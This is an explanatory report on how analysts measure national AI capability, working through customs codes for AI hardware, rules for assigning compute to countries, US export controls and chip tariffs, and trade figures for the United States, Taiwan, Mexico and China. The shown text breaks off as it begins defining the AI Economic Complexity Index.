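# Measuring national AI capability with trade, registration, procurement, patent, compute and benchmark data

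## What national AI capability means

National AI capability is what a country's firms, government and researchers can do with artificial intelligence. No single measure captures it, so analysts infer it from records that mostly exist for other reasons. These include customs records of exports and imports, regulators' registers of products and services, published government contracts, and patent applications. Analysts also use estimates of how many AI chips a country has and its models' scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. Each of these figures is an indicator, an observed quantity that analysts treat as evidence about capability.

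Different indicators put different countries first. Japan leads the trade index in *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which is based on exports of AI-enabling goods. These are about 100 product lines, listed by the World Trade Organization, that firms use to make or run AI. China leads in counts of AI patents, while Europe's combined portfolio of granted AI patents is smaller than Japan's, according to *Owning the Intelligence* (2025). The United States leads in compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. It has about 75 percent of the world total and China has 10 percent, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, reported by Digital Today. American models also score highest. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that by mid-2026 independent assessments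 placed the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind them.

Composite indices, which rescale several indicators and add them up with weights, can place the same country very differently. When Federal Reserve staff (2025) compared several of them, the United States ranked at or near the top of every one. China ranked just below it on some and well below most advanced economies on others.

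These results can all be correct. Japan exports an unusually broad and sophisticated range of the listed goods, and American firms have most of the chips. But it is a mistake to treat any one of these facts as a measure of "AI capability" as a whole, because the phrase covers several different things.

### Developing AI and deploying it

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and studies for Congress, published a framework for such comparisons in May 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines development as creating and refining AI tools or systems, and deployment as adopting and integrating them into practical use. A country can compete in one without the other, though GAO warns that a nation that mainly develops AI may miss the long-term benefits of using it.

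Developing AI and deploying it depend on different factors. GAO asked 57 experts to rank the factors that matter most for each. For development they overwhelmingly chose research, with data second, while for deployment their choices were spread fairly evenly over five factors. Wealth helps less with deployment than one might expect. Old government computer systems slow adoption in the United States, and GAO cites a report suggesting that lower-income countries with fewer such systems could bring AI into health care sooner than rich countries.

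Deployment is also poor evidence of development. Depp argued this in *Rethinking the Artificial Intelligence Race*, a paper from the years when engineers designed each AI program for one narrow task. He reasoned that an organization that gives a machine a critical job shows how much risk it tolerates and how much it fears its rivals, but the machine may still be bad. His premise is dated, since a single general model now does many jobs, but his conclusion is if anything stronger. A ministry almost anywhere can rent a foreign model within a day, so its use of AI reveals almost nothing about the country's own engineers. Depp goes too far when he advises observers to ignore deployment and judge countries by their scientific base, because deployment matters in itself to anyone studying productivity or public services.

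A separate distinction is between frontier models and commodity systems. A frontier model's general performance is at or near the best that any model has reached at a given date. A commodity system is an AI system that many suppliers can provide, usually built on older, smaller or openly available models. A city that buys software to read number plates is deploying a commodity system, and its contract would be much the same whether the country's best laboratory were one month or five years behind the frontier.

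The line between the two moves fast. Prabhakar and colleagues cite a more than 280-fold fall in the cost of querying a model at a fixed level of performance between late 2022 and late 2024. At a steady rate, that is a halving about every three months. By the end of such a period, many firms can afford performance that only a few laboratories could offer at the start. A lag of three to eight months therefore matters a lot to someone asking who leads at the frontier, but not much to a hospital choosing a transcription tool.

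Analysts also need to distinguish a country's current capability from how fast it is growing. Suppose one country has 100 units of computing power and adds 20 percent a year, while another has 25 units and doubles them every year. The first has four times as much computing power today, but the second overtakes it in under three years if both rates hold. They often don't, because fast growth from a small base tends to slow and because much reported growth consists of plans. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. He also quotes a former project manager who thinks that up to half of the capacity under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". Approved investment is therefore weak evidence of growth and no evidence of how many machines are running now.

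### Assigning a system to a country

To count a country's chips or models, an analyst must first decide which ones belong to it. Analysts commonly assign a system to a country by one of four rules: location (where the hardware is), ownership (who owns it), nationality (where its developer has its headquarters) or access (who can use it). All four give the same result for a computer that a university owns and keeps on campus, but they give different results for a growing share of the world's AI hardware.

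In March 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with the firm Aolani Cloud to deploy about 500 Nvidia computing systems in Malaysia. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 B200 chips, a US design that American rules bar from export to China. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani had about $100 million worth of hardware at the time.

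By location the cluster counts for Malaysia. The chips would enter through Malaysian customs and draw power from the Malaysian grid.

Ownership is harder to assign to a country. Aolani says its customers do not own the chips or have claims over them, which rules out ByteDance. But a group of investors, including a Singapore venture-capital firm, set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. A holding company there does not make the Cayman Islands a major power in AI.

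By company nationality, any model that ByteDance trains on the cluster is Chinese, even if its teams in Singapore, San Jose or Seattle do the work. An American company designed the chips, which would matter for a question about chip design.

Measured by access, the computing power counts for China, or at least for one Chinese firm, which planned to use it for research outside China and to serve customers worldwide. Malaysian researchers can use it only if Aolani rents them time.

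US export law now applies several of these rules at once. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, bases one licence requirement for advanced chips on nationality, meaning where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered (BIS 2026). In August 2026 the bureau's enforcement arm was compiling one list of countries from which smugglers move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

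A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 went further. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, which is a test of location. Customers with a US headquarters or parent can be exempt, which is a test of nationality. The rule also tests access, because exporters need a licence anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such service have 90 days to obtain a licence.

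Five days later Washington added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based chip firm, and six related companies to its trade blacklist. Mustaffa reports that Malaysia's trade ministry responded by having its investment agency warn data-centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven. Users can therefore lose access to hardware even when it has not moved.

Access comes closest to what capability means, since a firm can train a model only on machines it can use. It is also the least durable of the four. Counting by access suits an estimate of what ByteDance can build this year, but hardware on Chinese soil is a better measure of what China would still have after a complete ban.

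Even within one country, access to computing takes several forms. Prabhakar and colleagues distinguish between public supercomputers, private company clusters and commercial cloud regions (local groups of data centres that rent out computing services). A supercomputer's high place in a published ranking does not mean that outside researchers can use it or that it is suited to training AI models.

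### Drivers and signals

GAO divides indicators into drivers, which are actions or conditions that cause or enable an outcome, and signals, which describe progress toward that outcome. Research spending is a driver of AI development, and the resulting patents are a signal of it. Training workers to use AI is a driver of deployment, and the share of businesses that use AI is a signal of it.

GAO treats trade, chip sales, patents, notable models, supercomputers and data centres as possible signals. Its definitions extend easily to the other records, but compute fits awkwardly as a signal. GAO notes that data centres enable large-scale experiments, and under its definition anything that enables an outcome is a driver. Treating compute as a driver is also more useful to a forecaster, because the chips have to be in place before the model that needs them.

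| Record | Role | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Mainly a signal; imported chips are also a driver | Ability to make hardware and other goods; supply of equipment |
| Registration | Signal | Products and services that providers are bringing to market |
| Procurement | Signal; the money is also a driver | Government demand for AI and its deployment |
| Patents | Signal | Inventive activity |
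| Compute | Mainly a driver | Capacity to train and run models |
| Benchmarks | Signal | Performance of finished models |

Imports show why the sorting matters. GAO suggests that heavy imports of a particular AI good can signal an area where a nation is least competitive. That is sensible for measuring who makes chips, but imported chips also supply the computing power for next year's models. A country that imports more AI chips may be weak in manufacturing while building strength in development. An index that counts imports only as a minus, or only as a plus, reflects an unstated choice about which of these capabilities to measure.

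An analyst who adds a country's compute to its benchmark results as if they were independent evidence also partly counts its chips twice, because chips make better models possible and better models earn higher scores.

### Validity and reliability

An indicator is valid if it measures what the analyst wants to know about. It is reliable if repeating the measurement, by the same method or by another competent person, would give the same result. An indicator can have either property without the other.

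Moon and colleagues, for example, recomputed the scores in their Japan-first trade index from the derived tables to check consistency, and they state that this does not establish that the measures are valid. Anyone with the same customs data and formulas should find Japan first again, but that would not show whether exports of the listed goods amount to AI capability. The index leaves out model performance, software and services, access to computing power, and adoption. They present it as a measure of productive strength in goods and do not claim that it ranks overall national AI performance.

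Estimates of compute have roughly the opposite problem. Computing power is close to what someone asking about frontier development wants to measure, but companies rarely publish a complete inventory of their chips or figures on how fully they use them, so two careful estimators can reach different totals.

Repetition does not cure a bias, either. GAO's experts pointed out that data from professional networking sites can overrepresent Americans and English speakers. A second count of AI specialists on such a site would show the same American lead as the first, and both would exaggerate it. Job advertisements have a similar flaw as a stand-in for demand, because some companies advertise posts that they have no immediate intention of filling. (GAO files problems of accuracy and representativeness under "data reliability", so its use of the term takes in part of what validity means above.)

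An indicator is valid only for a particular question, so an analyst can't judge its validity until the question is definite. Patent counts, for example, may be a fair measure of inventive activity but a bad measure of how many nurses use AI.

### Three questions for forecasters

*Who will have the best model?* The answer depends on each country's single best model, which one laboratory can produce, so national totals of patents, researchers or exports are weak evidence. The direct evidence is benchmark results and the capability lag, which is the time between one country's best model reaching a level of performance and another country's best model reaching it. The main driver to track is compute, particularly how much a single developer can use for one training run. The developer's nationality is the natural basis for assigning models to countries, and the forecaster should also decide in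 advance whether unreleased models count.

*Who will have the most computing power?* To answer this, a forecaster adds up each country's computing power using evidence from chip sales, data centres and electricity supply. Benchmark scores are nearly irrelevant. The forecaster must first decide whether to count computing power by location, ownership or access. This choice affects the size of China's share more than it affects which country ranks first. On Epoch AI's figures, even if every chip outside the United States and China served Chinese firms, China's share would rise from about 10 percent to about 25 percent, still far below the United States' 75 percent.

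*Who will use AI most widely?* Business surveys are the best evidence, supplemented by records of model usage and government contracts. Commodity systems are good enough for most users, so a country can lead here without a frontier laboratory, a chip factory or many patents. A country of five million people could have the highest share of firms using AI but only a tiny share of the world's total use, so a forecast can't be scored unless it specifies which measure it means.

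## How customs codes identify AI goods

Every figure for AI trade is a sum of customs declarations, which record a product code for each good but not whether the good is AI-related. Almost all trading countries take the first six digits of that code from the Harmonized System (HS), the international classification that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. To measure AI trade, an analyst picks some HS codes and adds up the value that traders declared under them. The total depends heavily on which codes the analyst picks. For the first half of 2025, two reasonable selections gave world totals of $272 billion and $1.92 trillion.

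### How a shipment gets its code

Traders classify their own goods. A firm shipping circuit boards, or its customs broker, finds the wording in the schedule that fits the boards and enters the matching code on the declaration, along with their value, quantity and origin. Customs officers can challenge the choice, even after releasing the goods, and many firms ask for a ruling in advance. Statistical offices add up the declarations under each code and publish the totals without product names or model numbers.

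Customs codes are hard to assign. In 2025, after the United States began to require a valid code for any import worth more than $100, several major postal operators stopped sending parcels there, partly because they couldn't assign the codes. The disruption affected more than thirty countries, according to *ATLAS* (2025), a paper on automating classification with language models.

An HS code becomes more specific from left to right. In 8471.50, which covers complete AI servers, 84 is the chapter for machinery, 8471 is the heading for computers and 8471.50 is the subheading for processing units. Six digits are enough to separate a processor (8542.31) from a memory chip (8542.32), or a laptop (8471.30) from a machine for making chips (8486.20). But an AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, falls under the same "processors and controllers" code as the controller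 in a washing machine, although the accelerator may cost ten thousand times as much. The code also does not show what the buyer will do with the goods, so a server for training language models is counted in the same total as an identical one for forecasting the weather.

Each country can add its own digits. Codes in the European Union's basic schedule have eight digits, and those in the US tariff schedule have ten. The first eight US digits set the duty, and the last two are only for statistics. The US can change those two on its own. The US International Trade Commission's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* lists dozens of changes, including a February 2026 split of spinach into certified organic and other. Extra digits can isolate products that the HS groups together. The US code 8542.31.0040, for example, covers graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of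 AI accelerator. But other countries need not have a matching code, so comparisons between countries usually stop at six digits.

### One accelerator under four codes

An accelerator changes customs code as manufacturers build it into larger products. Most of the examples below come from *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a note by US Federal Reserve Board staff.

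| Form in which it crosses the border | HS code | What the code covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chip | 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | A GPU before assembly |
| Card | 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Nvidia GeForce RTX graphics card |
| Board carrying several accelerators | 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Nvidia HGX baseboard |
| Complete server | 8471.50 | Processing units | Nvidia DGX server |

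None of these codes is exclusive to AI. The GeForce card in the table belongs to a line that Nvidia sells mainly to gamers, and 8473.30 also covers memory modules and cooling parts for office computers.

Customs also records the full value of a product each time it crosses a border. Suppose a Taiwanese firm sends boards worth $100 million to Mexico, where a factory builds them into servers worth $130 million and ships them to Texas. World trade statistics then show $230 million, which counts the boards twice. This route is common because Mexico assembles much of the hardware for the American market and gets a significant part of its inputs from Taiwan. World AI trade can therefore rise simply because firms spread assembly over more countries.

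The sequence of codes probably explains why de Soyres and colleagues found import volumes under the American code for GPUs far below what they would expect from the number of chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia. They suggest that manufacturers may mount the chips on cards or in servers before exporting them. The chips would then enter the United States under the codes for parts, boards and servers.

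The note does not give the size of the shortfall or rule out other causes, such as wrong declarations. A US decision from a month earlier supports its explanation, though. In January 2026 the government put a tariff on certain AI chips under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, but left out the code for bare chips. The law firm Pillsbury notes in its analysis of the tariff that semiconductors typically enter the country inside other products. An analyst who trusted the GPU code because of its name would conclude that the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, buys rather few of the chips.

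### Three definitions of AI trade

De Soyres and colleagues count only the codes for servers, boards and parts. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses about 100 codes, listed in an annex to its *World Trade Report 2025*. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) uses only US data and covers 645 ten-digit codes.

| Definition | Codes | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Soyres and colleagues | 3, at six digits | $272 billion worldwide, first half of 2025 | About 2% of world goods trade |
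| WTO | About 100, at six digits | $1.92 trillion worldwide, first half of 2025 | 15% of world goods trade |
| Waugh | 645, at ten digits | Roughly $650 billion of US imports in 2025 (inferred below) | 23% of US imports |

The 23 percent share describes one country that is buying AI hardware at an exceptionally high rate, so it is not comparable with the other two shares.

The Federal Reserve definition mainly covers computing hardware. Its total grew by 65 percent in a year, and its share of world goods trade roughly doubled from about 1 percent in 2018. It leaves out memory chips that firms ship separately, most network equipment and all the machines that make chips. The Federal Reserve paper acknowledges that the total can be too low because of these omissions, or too high because it includes ordinary computers and parts.

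The WTO list is much broader. The WTO Secretariat took the semiconductors and intermediate inputs from comments that the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, had submitted to a US tariff investigation, then shortened the more detailed codes to six digits. Chipmakers need cleanroom overalls, so the list includes 6211.43, which covers women's tracksuits and other garments of man-made fibres. It also has valves, brushes, plastic boxes and "other articles" of plastic. The list includes 8471.50, the server code, because firms use computers to design and test semiconductors, and the entry doesn't mention running AI models. Some explanations are wrong. For example, the list describes optical-fibre cables as capacitors, and thyristors, a kind of electronic switch, as LEDs.

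A total from this list is best read as trade in what chip factories and the computer industry need. Such totals are useful for studying supply chains, but many headlines about AI and world trade also use them, including PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth*, which reports the WTO's figures for the first half of 2025.

All three Federal Reserve codes are on the WTO list. They made up about a seventh of the list's value but about a third of its growth. They accounted for only about 15 percent of all growth in world trade, compared with 43 percent for the whole list. These figures are rough because the two organizations don't use identical data. The rest of the list grew by about 15 percent, while goods outside it grew by less than 4 percent, but the list's totals can't show how much of the extra growth came from AI and how much from ordinary electronics.

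The WTO secretariat's slide deck *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026) puts trade in AI-enabling goods at $2.30 trillion in 2023, $3.43 trillion in 2024 and $4.18 trillion in 2025, when it was about 17 percent of world trade. The figures rise 49 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025. The chart draws on two WTO publications, so the 2023 figure may have been calculated differently, and a forecaster would need to check this before fitting a trend through all three points.

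### Waugh's classification by language model

Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, asked what the United States buys to build and run AI infrastructure. Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) reports that the bank's president kept asking why trade with Mexico had not fallen despite new tariffs. Waugh could not have answered him using only a list of chip codes, because much of what a data centre needs is electrical and cooling equipment.

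Waugh had a large language model sort the 18,364 ten-digit codes in the US import data into high, medium and low relevance to AI. Waugh instructed the model to cross-reference each code with a standard classification of American industries. The model also wrote an explanation of each decision, which readers can look up. It marked 645 codes (3.5 percent) as highly relevant. Those codes accounted for 23 percent of US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023.

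Computing hardware makes up about half of the value, and power equipment, networking, cooling and special materials make up the rest. Between 2023 and 2025, imports grew by 72.6 percent in the high-relevance group and 2.5 percent in the low-relevance group. By January 2026, high-relevance imports were 111 percent above their monthly average for 2023, and low-relevance imports were 14 percent below theirs.

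Waugh tested the result by rewording the prompt and by matching products with a coarser technique that used no language model. Both tests gave similar results, according to *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026), the bank's own summary of the paper. The two groups also moved almost identically before 2024, which makes it less likely that the model had picked products that were already growing fast.

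These checks are good evidence that the list is reliable, but weaker evidence that it is valid. No customs record shows what share of a product went to data centres, so there was nothing to test the model's judgments against. The jump in the whole group also doesn't prove that each part belongs in it. Imports of computing hardware have at least doubled since 2023, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Conversable Economist's *How AI Boosts International Trade* (2026). If hardware is half of the total today, the other half can have grown by at most about 50 percent. That is still fast, but some of this growth could have causes unrelated to AI.

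Tariffs also gave importers of borderline products a reason to choose codes in Waugh's AI group. At the end of 2025 the effective tariff was 4.5 percent on that group and 12.1 percent on other goods. Relabelling may have added to the boom in 2025, but it can't explain all of it, because the two groups began to diverge in early 2024, before those tariffs.

#### Refined copper

The 645 codes cover refined copper cathodes, the metal plates that manufacturers make into wire. The import value of these cathodes has risen by 150 percent since 2023. Waugh defends his broad list by arguing that a narrow set of semiconductor codes "would miss these products entirely".

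He is right that they are part of the cost of the build-out. Data centres need a great deal of copper, so anyone estimating how AI affects the trade balance or metal prices should count it. But the method counts either all the imports under a customs code or none of them. If data centres took a quarter of the imported copper and the rest went into house wiring and cars, the measure would overstate the data centres' share fourfold. Axios makes the same point about cooling systems, which also go into apartment buildings and office towers. The paper also doesn't separate prices from quantities, and traders rushed copper into the United States in 2025 because they expected a tariff on it. Copper imports are very weak evidence of national AI capability, because they may show that a country is building something but not how many accelerators it will house.

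#### The $379 billion figure

Horwich puts imports of AI-relevant products in 2025 at $379 billion, which is inconsistent with a 23 percent share of goods imports. The United States imports more than $3 trillion of goods a year, so $379 billion would be at most 13 percent.

Waugh's abstract gives no dollar total for these imports, but a Fortune article, *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market* (Bove, 2026), reports related figures from the paper. Waugh estimated that the US trade deficit would have been $194 billion smaller if AI trade had grown only as fast as other trade since 2023. That is the difference between $265 billion of imports and $71 billion of exports. The $265 billion is therefore the extra imports due to faster growth, although Bove words it as if it were the total.

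If B is the value of AI imports in 2023, then

B × (1.726 − 1.025) = $265 billion

and B comes to $378 billion. The $379 billion is almost certainly the total for 2023, which Horwich's article attaches to the wrong year. Growth of 72.6 percent then gives about $654 billion for 2025.

If $654 billion is 23 percent of all imports, those imports come to about $2.8 trillion, somewhat less than the official total, possibly because Waugh's calculation excludes some products, such as those of medium relevance. But a figure near $650 billion is far more plausible than $379 billion, and anyone who has used the lower figure for 2025 should replace it.

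### When two countries code the same trade differently

Analysts can misread trade data if they look at each code separately, even when the list of codes is good. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded roughly $13 billion of trade with the other across the three Federal Reserve codes, but they classified the same shipments differently. The United States recorded most of the trade under 8471.50, the code for servers. Taiwan recorded more under each of 8471.80 and 8473.30, which cover boards and parts, than under 8471.50.

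The exporter and the importer file separate declarations, so they can record the same goods under different customs codes. For example, they could plausibly classify a nearly complete server without its case or memory as a processing unit, another type of unit or a part.

When two countries record the same goods under different codes, adding the codes together solves the problem. In an invented example, the United States records $8 billion as servers, $3 billion as boards and $2 billion as parts, while Taiwan records $3 billion, $5 billion and $5 billion. They disagree about every code, but both totals are $13 billion, because moving a shipment from one code to another within the group doesn't change the sum.

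Grouping codes works only if the group includes every code that either country might use. If Taiwanese exporters declared some boards as bare chips, which are outside the group, the two countries' totals would differ. Since both countries report about $13 billion, the three codes seem to cover nearly all the goods that they classify differently. Investigators sometimes treat a gap between the totals as a sign of smuggling.

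However, the sum hides whether a country sells boards or finished servers. Analysts need that detail to work out where assembly takes place, but the records conflict on it. Any index that scores countries product by product, such as the trade index that puts Japan first, has no protection against such mismatches.

### Defining chips by performance

No HS code isolates AI chips, but a tariff can apply criteria beyond the codes. On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on what his proclamation calls a "very narrow category" of semiconductors (*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, Federal Register, 2026). The duty covers products in 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 only if they are or contain logic chips that meet a technical test.

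The test has two parts. One is total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules define using a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works on. The other is how fast data can move between the chip and its memory.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower range | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Upper range | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

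This definition is far better than anything in the HS, since neither a washing-machine controller nor a gaming card can meet it. The tariff schedule also has separate headings for exempt imports, covering those for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. An importer who wants an exemption has to declare the matching heading. In principle, American customs could then report how buyers intended to use the hardware, which ordinary trade data never show.

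The ranges are too narrow for a general statistic, though, because they fit only two products. Nvidia's older H100 has about the same processing performance as the H200 but slower memory, so it falls outside them, and the newer B200 is too fast for either range. Importers describe the intended use themselves, and a wrong description can save them the 25 percent tariff. The recorded value covers the whole board or server, so it doesn't show how many chips were imported. The series could also stop at any time, because the president can change or end the tariff. The proclamation ordered a review of the market for data-centre chips by July 2026.

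The value declared under the dutiable heading, 9903.79.01, could still be a fair indicator of H200-class hardware bound for China. Pillsbury points out that the exemptions cover nearly all domestic uses, so in practice the duty falls on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. Export rules issued the same week allowed case-by-case licences for such chips only if they were shipped from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan had to go there first. Pillsbury also notes that firms may be able to bring chips in for testing under a temporary bond and send them on without paying duty, so the indicator could miss some shipments.

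The HS will change on 1 January 2028, but the changes probably won't make AI goods much easier to identify. According to the WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*, the new edition adds 428 subheadings and deletes 172. The major changes concern medical supplies, vaccines, dietary supplements and plastics. The summary refers in general terms to technological progress but does not mention chips, servers or accelerators. The review that produced the new edition began in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and ended in June 2025. If the WCO returns to its normal five-year cycle, the next chance for an international AI code will come around 2033.

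The 2028 revision of the HS will still create work for analysts, because the WTO's list of AI goods will need a new version. WTO's *AI-Enabling Products* (2025) already provides separate versions for the 2017 and 2022 editions. The 2028 edition adds subheadings for plastic packaging such as boxes and bags, which may make the list's coverage of plastic boxes more precise.

A country that wants usable customs codes for AI goods sooner can create its own. The United States could add statistical digits that divide 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 by processing performance, as it has added digits to divide spinach imports. It could set a minimum performance but no maximum, so that the new codes would still cover newer chips. It would have to raise the minimum every few years to keep out commodity hardware. Analysts could check the US figures against those of Taiwan and Mexico only if both adopted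 the same split.

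## What a country's exports and imports show

Once analysts have chosen a list of codes, they usually compare countries by how much they trade under it. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A country exports what its firms make competitively and imports what they don't.
2. AI goods embody AI capability.
3. Therefore large exports of AI goods show strength in AI, and large imports show weakness.

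GAO makes a cautious version of this argument, treating heavy exports of AI goods and services as a sign that domestic firms have the scale, capacity for innovation and efficiency to compete abroad. It also says heavy imports can be a sign of weakness.

For a single product, the first premise is a decent rule of thumb, because firms rarely keep exporting what their rivals make better and cheaper. It fails when the exporter did little of the work, or when a country's buyers want far more than domestic firms could make. The second premise is less reliable, because building a server takes different skills from training a good model on it, and customs records don't show whether the server's users have those training skills.

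### The United States: heavy imports and the best models

The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026). The categories include laptops and ordinary chips as well as AI hardware.

| January to July | Imports 2025 | Imports 2026 | Exports 2025 | Exports 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
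| Computers | 109.9 | 220.8 | 23.0 | 37.5 |
| Computer accessories | 80.0 | 133.3 | 31.2 | 47.0 |
| Semiconductors | 43.8 | 75.0 | 39.5 | 49.0 |
| Total | 233.7 | 429.2 | 93.7 | 133.6 |

A trade deficit in these goods doesn't by itself show that a country is weak in AI, because imports rise with what its buyers want and can pay for as well as with what it can't make. The United States' deficit grew from $140 billion to $296 billion in a year, yet the country has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and the highest-scoring models. A country with no AI industry would import hardly any AI servers, so ranking countries by their deficits would put it ahead of the United States.

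The figures support the narrower conclusion that American data centres depend on foreign factories. *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Marco Förster, a trade adviser, as saying that no tariff can change this in the short run.

The overall trade balance is no better a measure of AI strength. The US deficit in goods and services narrowed by 12 percent in the first nine months of 2026, during the AI boom. Through July, imports of goods outside the three categories in the table fell by $172 billion, offsetting most of the surge in imports of computers and chips. Osmonbekov also reports a simulation by the economist Jason Furman, who found that without the AI boom the 2026 deficit could have fallen to its lowest share of GDP since 1998.

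### Taiwan: strength in hardware

De Soyres and colleagues, using their three codes for servers, boards and parts, found that Taiwan's AI exports to the United States were worth roughly 14 percent of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025. Three Taiwanese companies, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build most of the world's AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China* (2026). Taiwan's exports of machinery, the HS chapter that includes computers, almost doubled in 2025 to $239 billion, and 61 percent of them went to the United States.

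Taiwan's large exports show its strength in making hardware, but the leading models come from American and Chinese laboratories. An analyst using only customs data would wrongly conclude that Taiwan develops those models.

What Taiwan sells also depends on the buyer. Machinery made up about 74 percent of its exports to the United States in 2025. About 69 percent of its exports to China were electrical goods, the chapter that includes chips. So Americans mostly buy finished machines, while Chinese firms mostly buy components. (Tom's Hardware describes a different figure, a flat $7.7 billion, as Taiwan's chip exports to China. By its own earlier definition of the codes, the chips belong to the electrical goods, which were worth $69 billion and grew by 6 percent.)

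The United States' share of Taiwan's exports has kept rising, reaching 31.7 percent in the first ten months of 2026, its highest in 36 years (何, 2026, *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*). The share going to China and Hong Kong was 23.8 percent, the lowest in 27 years, although the dollar value of those exports grew 43 percent in the year to October.

### Mexico: gross exports and value added

Few people would put Mexico among the leading AI countries, but Axios reports that it supplies about a quarter of US imports of AI-related goods on Waugh's broad list, more than any other country. Total US imports from Mexico, including cars and much else, reached a record $60.5 billion in July 2026 (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026).

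Customs data show gross exports, meaning the full value of a product at the border regardless of who did the work. Domestic value added is the part that the exporting country contributed itself:

domestic value added = gross exports − foreign content

The hypothetical Mexican factory that builds servers from $100 million of Taiwanese boards has gross exports of $130 million, but Mexico adds at most $30 million of that, or 23 percent, and less if the factory also imports power supplies and cases. De Soyres and colleagues don't estimate how much value Mexico actually adds. Mexico's share is probably higher in electrical and cooling equipment, which helps explain its high place on Waugh's list.

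Taiwan's AI exports to the United States are worth 14 percent of its GDP, but they generate a smaller share of it because GDP counts only the value added in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware, an AI server typically holds eight accelerators at around $50,000 each. Part of that $400,000 pays for design work in the United States. If foreign parts and design made up half the value of these exports, they would generate 7 percent of Taiwan's GDP.

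That half is only an assumption, but the foreign content is clearly large. In October 2026 Taiwan's exports were 58.9 percent higher than a year earlier and its imports 75.1 percent higher, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). That works out at about $36 billion more exports and $30 billion more imports. Some of the extra imports were surely fuel, consumer goods or machines for new chip factories, so the rise in imports doesn't measure the foreign content of exports exactly.

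Economists estimate value added by linking countries' input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others. These tables use broad industries, such as all electronics, and usually appear years late, so they can't isolate AI servers in 2026.

#### Re-exports

A re-export is a foreign good that enters a country and leaves again largely unchanged. US statistics count re-exports as American exports, even though the US adds almost nothing to them. In July 2026 re-exports to Canada came to $4.9 billion, about a sixth of all US exports there. Canadian statisticians assign imports to their country of origin, so a Taiwanese server that passes through an Ohio warehouse on its way to Canada is an American export in US figures and an import from Taiwan in Canadian ones.

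Government rules can also create re-exports. If China-bound H200-class chips formally enter the United States on the way, they count as US imports and then as US exports, although no American factory made them.

### China: three reasons for a fall in imports

China's imports under the three server codes surged in early 2025 and fell in the second quarter. De Soyres and colleagues think the surge came from buyers stocking up early and link the fall to geopolitical tensions and export restrictions.

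China's chip imports would fall if its data centres switched to Chinese chips, which would be a gain in capability. They would also fall after a foreign refusal to sell, which would leave China with less hardware than it wants, or after buyers had stocked up early, which only moves purchases from one quarter to another. Because imports fall in all three cases, import figures alone can't show whether China is getting stronger.

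Despite the fall in the second quarter, China's imports of data-processing machines grew strongly over 2025 as a whole, according to *AI-driven trade boom masks broader slowdown* (2026) from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. This growth almost offset the net decline in China's other imports. UNCTAD covers a full year and a different set of products, so its finding is compatible with the Federal Reserve's.

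China's import data also exclude hardware that Chinese firms use abroad, such as ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. To explain a fall in China's imports, an analyst needs other evidence, such as the output of Chinese chipmakers and foreign governments' licensing decisions. Imports of chipmaking machines may also help, because they should rise before domestic chips replace foreign ones.

### The AI Economic Complexity Index

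The trade index that puts Japan first is the AI Economic Complexity Index (AECI), by Moon and colleagues. It reflects how many of the goods on the WTO's list a country specializes in, with more credit for complex goods. It ignores imports and the total value of exports. The index uses 103 goods and data on 228 economies, ending in 2023.

They first calculate revealed comparative advantage (RCA) for each country and good:

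RCA = (the good's share of the country's exports) ÷ (the good's share of world exports)

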